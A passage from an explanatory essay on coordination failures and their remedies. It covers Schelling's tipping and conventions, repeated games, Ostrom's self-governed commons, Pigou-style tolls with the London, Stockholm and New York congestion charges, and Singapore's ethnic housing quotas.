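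The timing of a move can also mislead. Schelling described a study by A. J. Mayer of a neighbourhood of about 700 houses, where black families bought a few homes in 1955. The third sale convinced everyone that the area would become mixed. A year later black families had bought 40 houses, and after another two years more than half the residents were black. A white family that sold after the third sale might have been unwilling to live near three black families among 700, or it might have been content with an evenly mixed area but afraid that prices would fall before it could sell. It would have moved at the same time in either case, so a researcher would have to ask the family what it expected to happen next.

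## What closes the gap?

The right remedy depends on what keeps people in the worse pattern. The white families who sold after the third sale in Mayer's neighbourhood might have stayed if someone had convinced them that the others would. This would have worked on families who feared a fall in prices, but not on families who didn't want any black neighbours.

Planetizen's *Nobel Prize Winner's Work Influenced Planning* sums up the remedies in Schelling's 1971 essay as better communication, changed incentives, and commands where needed, such as traffic lights. They suit different failures:

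| What goes wrong | Example | What can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is in the worse of two equilibria | A country that drives on the inconvenient side of the road | An announcement and a date for switching |
| Each person gains by leaving the better pattern | Spectators who stand up to see | A rule, an enforceable contract, a price or repeated dealings |
| The highest total leaves some people worse off | Herders who move to the poorer pasture | One of those, plus compensation or taking turns |
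| The total is fixed | Ten players and nine chairs | Another chair |

### When an announcement is enough

Schelling (1969) gave left-hand driving as an example of a convention that can last, however inefficient, until somebody organises a change. Sweden made such a change, from left to right, on 3 September 1967. Its neighbours drove on the right, but 83% of Swedish voters had rejected a switch in 1955. The few drivers on the roads stopped at ten to five in the morning, crossed to the right-hand side and set off again at five. The police had little to enforce after that, because keeping left would have meant driving into oncoming traffic.

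Schelling thought an established habit was harder to change than a first choice, because everyone waits for the others to go first. One solution is a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed it. If a practice lasts only if three-quarters of a town follows it, each person can safely promise to adopt it on the condition that three-quarters of the town makes the same promise.

Schelling also showed that an extra option can get people to the better equilibrium even if nobody ends up choosing it. Suppose Left has a payoff of 4x and Right has a payoff of 8x − 3, where x is the share of people who have given up Left. Nobody switches to Right on their own, because the first person to do so gets −3 instead of 0. Now add a halfway option with a payoff of 4x + 0.5. It is always better than Left, so people move to it one by one. Once more than seven-eighths of them have switched,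 Right is better than the halfway option, so everyone moves on to Right and gets 5. Schelling left readers to think of a real case. A light, discreet helmet might have worked this way in hockey.

### When people meet again

Spectators who have agreed to sit are still tempted to stand. In the earlier example, each gets 10 if everyone sits, 13 for standing alone and 8 if everyone stands. If the same people meet every week, and one person's standing would make all the others stand from then on, that person gains 3 once by standing and loses 2 in every later week. Standing leaves that person worse off on average if the chance of each next meeting is above 60%.

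Platt reported that his institute at the University of Michigan had run thousands of games like this, with students playing for real money. Players tended to lock into steady cooperation or steady conflict, apparently depending on how the first few rounds went.

Repeated dealings work less well in large crowds. If one person in a crowd of 200 stands up, the other 199 are unlikely to respond by standing for the rest of the season. Schelling noted that discipline usually depends on whether people can observe each person's choice or only the total.

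A contract can work when people won't meet again. Platt described an auction, invented by the economist Martin Shubik, in which the top two bidders both pay but only the higher one gets the prize, a dollar. When the bids are $1 and 95 cents, the lower bidder loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. So both keep bidding, and in one test with play money the bids reached $4. Platt's solution was a side agreement in which, for example, the two stop at 25 and 20 cents, pay 45 cents between them and split the 55 cents left from the dollar.

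### Commons that people govern themselves

Hardin's herders ruin their pasture because nothing restrains them. Platt thought Hardin had made the real cattle owners "a good deal more stupid than they actually were". The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, gathered evidence that supports Platt. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and water for centuries without a government forcing them to.

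The Swiss village of Törbel has had a rule since 1517 that nobody may send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they can feed over the winter. The rule limits the herd, and neighbours can easily check that it is followed. The local official who fined people for breaking it kept half of each fine, so he had a reason to look for violations.

Each September, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots for named fishing spots, and each day every boat moved one spot east. In January they reversed direction. Everyone got the same chance at the best spots, and if anyone stayed too long at a good one, the fisher whose turn it was would notice.

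Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements shared several conditions. It was clear who could use the resource and where it ended. The rules suited local conditions, and the people who had to follow them could help change them. Users monitored each other or paid a monitor who answered to them. Penalties started small and increased with repeat offences. People had a cheap way to settle disputes, and the government let them organise. Large systems were made up of smaller groups.

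Ostrom had picked out these successes, which were in communities of 50 to 15,000 people. She also described failures, including two other Turkish fisheries. In 2010 Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 studies of such communities and found that the conditions were well supported. But the conditions are hard to satisfy on a city's roads, where most drivers are strangers who will never meet again.

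### A charge equal to the harm

A price can close the gap among strangers. On Pigou's roads, the best pattern puts half of the 1,000 drivers on the narrow road, where each car delays the others by a total of 30 minutes. The toll on that road should therefore equal the value of 30 minutes to a driver.

Suppose every driver values an hour at $20 and the city charges $10 to use the narrow road. When half the drivers use it, the trip takes 30 minutes and the toll is equivalent to another 30, so it is as bad as the 60-minute trip on the wide road. The narrow road becomes the worse choice if more drivers take it and the better choice if fewer do, so the even split lasts even if the drivers, unlike the altruists in the model city, don't care about each other.

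But the drivers are no better off yet. The 500 on the wide road still need 60 minutes, and the 500 on the narrow road save 30 minutes but pay $10. The city holds the whole gain, because the drivers save 250 hours a day, worth $5,000, and the charge raises exactly $5,000. If the city gives each driver $5 back, they are all as well off as if the trip took 45 minutes. If collecting the charge uses up all the money, nobody gains.

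Without a charge, the narrow road benefits nobody, because it takes as long as the wide one. Similarly, Schelling (1969) pointed out that new turnpikes are only worth having if traffic is kept below the level at which they are no better than the alternatives.

In practice some people value their time more than others. Someone whose time is worth $40 an hour gains $10 by paying the charge, while someone whose time is worth $10 an hour takes the wide road. That person loses nothing on Pigou's roads, because the wide road takes 60 minutes either way. The two shared pastures are a harder case, because when 20 cows move to the hillside, every cow there brings in $5 less than before.

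A charge can also solve this problem if the herders share the money. At the best split, with 40 cows in the meadow and 60 on the hillside, each cow in the meadow costs the other meadow cows about $40 in total. It also saves the hillside cows about $15 by staying off the hillside, so the net harm is $25. A $25 charge on each meadow herder raises $1,000, or $10 for each of the 100 herders. Everyone then ends up with $45, the same as when the meadow herders paid the others directly.

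### London and Stockholm

London began charging £5 a day to drive into its centre on weekdays in February 2003. In the first year, traffic entering the zone fell by 18%, and congestion, which the city measures as the delay compared with empty roads, fell by 30%. By 2007 delays had returned to about their old level, although fewer vehicles were entering the zone than before the charge. Transport for London blamed roadworks and changes that took road space away from cars.

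Stockholm tested a congestion charge from January to July 2006, with the highest rates at rush hour. Traffic across the inner-city boundary fell by about 20%, and most of it came back when the trial ended. Polls before the trial had shown that most residents opposed the charge, but in September about 53% of the city's voters supported it. Several surrounding towns held their own votes, and most voted against it. The charge became permanent in August 2007, and traffic fell again.

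### New York

New York took much longer. In the 1950s, the economist William Vickrey proposed charging drivers in Manhattan, and later plans failed in 1977, 1987 and 2008. The state governor paused the current scheme in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, and brought it back at $9 instead of the $15 that the board of the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) had approved. Since 5 January 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times. The money goes to the MTA, which runs the subway and buses.

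Fewer vehicles now enter the zone. The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) reports a fall of 11% for January to October 2025. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) compares weekdays from March to mid-September 2026 with the same period of 2025 and finds a further fall of 3.4%. Together, these falls come to about 14%, close to the 15% that the MTA now reports, according to Nessen's *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (2026).

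It is harder to say how much faster the traffic moves:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average speed in and around the zone, 2025 against 2024 (MTA) | Up 4.6% |
| Bus speeds in the zone (MTA) | Up 2.3% |
| Bridges and tunnels into the zone, weekday mornings (MTA) | Up 23% |
| Yellow taxis (SparkyData, from city records) | 6.5 mph, the lowest on record |

These figures compare speeds before and after the toll began, so other changes in the city affect them too. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used anonymised Google Maps trips to estimate what would have happened without the toll, combining other large American cities into a stand-in for New York. They found that the toll had raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, probably because some drivers came back when they learned the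 roads were faster. The toll keeps the others from returning, whereas a new road can fill up until it is no faster than the old one.

The taxi figure does not contradict this estimate, since speeds may have fallen further without the toll. But SparkyData notes that the number of vehicles entering central Manhattan has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, and taxis still got slower in the 2010s, so fewer vehicles did not guarantee faster streets, as in London. Taxis and app-based cars make up more than a third of weekday entries, and their passengers usually pay only 75 cents or $1.50 a trip. Their entries rose 2% in 2026, while those of cars, pickups and vans fell 7%.

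In New York, unlike on Pigou's roads, many drivers who don't pay also gain. If half the cars on a road are heading to or from the zone, and a tenth of those trips stop, the road has 5% fewer cars. Cook and colleagues found that trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4–1.9% faster. There are so many of these trips that their small savings make up most of the benefit to drivers.

Whether the paying drivers gain depends on where they come from. Someone who drives three miles into the zone and three miles out, at 8 mph, spends 45 minutes there. An 11% rise in speed saves about four and a half minutes, which justifies the $9 toll only if the driver values an hour at about $120 or more. But the MTA says that some drivers save as much as 15 minutes each way, and for them the toll is worth paying if they value an hour at $18 or more. Many of the others will gain only if the city spends the money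 in ways that benefit them.

### What the critics dispute

Mike Lawler, a congressman from the New York suburbs, calls the toll "a cash grab", according to Komanoff's (2026) column defending the toll, *Rep. Lawler Calls Congestion Pricing 'A Cash Grab'*. The toll raised over $550 million after running costs in its first year, and the MTA is using the revenue to back $15 billion of transit projects. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* estimates that drivers and passengers paid about $700 million, and that the MTA probably spent a similar amount designing and building the system. In Pigou's road example, the revenue is the whole gain, so raising money is not an argument against a charge. The question is whether the projects are worth what they cost, and it will take years to find out.

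Supporters have also claimed benefits that the evidence doesn't clearly show. Janno Lieber, who chairs the MTA, said in November 2026 that improvements in air quality had been documented, Nessen reports. But a city study found that almost none of the first year's changes in pollution were statistically significant, according to Spangler's *congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality* (2026). Cook and colleagues also found no detectable effect on fine particles, or on spending in shops and restaurants. The spending result counts against opponents who predicted that businesses would flee.

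The effect of congestion pricing on emergency response times is also disputed. King (2026), in *NYC Congestion Pricing Cut EMS Response Times By Over A Minute*, reports a large improvement for ambulances. According to ABC7 New York's *Has Congestion Pricing reduced 911 response times?* (2026), the fire department said its firefighters reached emergencies in the zone one second faster on average in 2025 and called response times "basically flat". Both reports may be right, because they concern different crews.

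Two suburban counties argued in court that the toll discriminated against their residents and restricted the right to travel. Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing* reports that a federal appeals court rejected their arguments in July 2026. The Trump administration had tried to revoke the scheme's approval, and in September it was still fighting a ruling against it. In November it offered other cities $100 million in grants for traffic schemes, including congestion pricing.

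Public opinion of New York's toll improved after it began, as had happened in Stockholm. One explanation, which Cook and colleagues cite, is that people find it hard to predict what will happen when everybody responds to a charge. For example, a driver can easily imagine paying $9 but not driving through an emptier tunnel.

### A cap on numbers

Most people in Singapore live in flats built by the government, which since 1989 has capped the share of each ethnic group in every block and neighbourhood. Under the limits set in 2010, a block can be at most 87% Chinese, 25% Malay, and 15% Indian and other groups. Nobody has to move out if a group is over its limit in a block, but no sale may raise that group's share further.

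This is much like the limit that kept Schelling's neighbourhood mixed when too many tolerant white people wanted to move in. To study whether Singaporeans have preferences that make such a limit useful, the economist Maisy Wong matched more than 500,000 phone book names to ethnic groups and used the quotas to estimate how people chose where to live. Her 2013 paper found that every group wanted some neighbours of its own kind but, once it had enough, preferred the next neighbour to come from another group. People with tastes like these may need help to live the way they want, since Zhang's model city separated even though its residents liked an even mixture best.

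However, the quotas don't achieve the best mixture. In Wong's simulations, only about 30% of neighbourhoods are close to the pattern that would maximise residents' welfare. A cap rules out the extremes but still allows many different mixtures.

It also burdens some sellers more than others. Suppose a block of 100 flats has reached its limit of 87 Chinese households. A Chinese owner can sell to anyone, because a Chinese buyer would leave the number unchanged. An Indian owner can't sell to a Chinese buyer, and about three-quarters of Singaporeans are Chinese. With far fewer possible buyers, the Indian owner may have to wait longer or accept less. In a 2014 paper, Wong found that the quotas affected resale prices. In 2022 the government began offering to buy flats from some owners who could not find a buyer.

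Singapore could have compensated these owners from the start, as the herders in the meadow compensate those on the hillside. Without compensation, the minority owners pay for a mixture that benefits everybody.

### Who knows the right number?

All of these remedies require someone to choose a price, a limit or a date. A charge does not have to be exactly right. On Pigou's roads, charges other than the best one still help unless they are far too high:

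| Charge, in minutes of a driver's time | Share on the narrow road | Average trip, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 60 |
| 15 | 3/4 | 48.75 |
| 30 | 1/2 | 45 |
| 45 | 1/4 | 48.75 |
| 60 | None | 60 |

A charge 50% below or above the best one still achieves three-quarters of the gain. But the higher charge, worth 45 minutes, can do harm on a quiet day. If only 400 people are driving, the average trip is shortest if they all take the narrow road, which then takes 24 minutes. The charge would send 150 of them to the wide road and raise the average to about 32 minutes. Cook and colleagues point out that real schemes often charge a flat rate and cover only some roads and times, so they fall well short of the ideal.

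Rules can also be too strict. Schelling imagined a scheme to reduce congestion in which people drive three days a week and take the train on the other two. If limiting people to four days of driving would remove most of the congestion, requiring a second day on the train does people more harm than good.

### Whose problem is it?

Some groups are better left unorganised. Schelling's examples included companies forming a monopoly and bigots organising a boycott. The two bidders who agreed to stop at 25 cents gained, but the auctioneer lost money.

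The deeds that barred American homeowners from selling to black buyers were a solution of this kind. Each white owner could gain by selling to the highest bidder but wanted the neighbours not to. The deeds, which the courts enforced, removed the temptation. This is the theory's remedy for a many-person prisoner's dilemma, and it kept black families out of much of the country's housing. Ostrom's first condition, a clear line between those who may use a resource and those who may not, can also shut out people who need the resource. So before helping a group to cooperate, it's important to consider how its cooperation will affect people outside the group.

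People may also value having the choice. The payoffs in these examples are minutes, dollars and views of the stage, and leave out how people feel about obeying a rule. Schelling noticed that these feelings could count for or against a rule. He thought motorcyclists probably wore their helmets more gladly in states that required them. Other riders resent the same law, and a full count of the payoffs would have to include their resentment.

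A price interferes less with choice than a ban does, at least for people who can afford it. A driver who needs to take a car into Manhattan can pay $9 and go, but an Indian owner in a block that has reached its limit on Chinese households can't sell to a Chinese buyer at any price.
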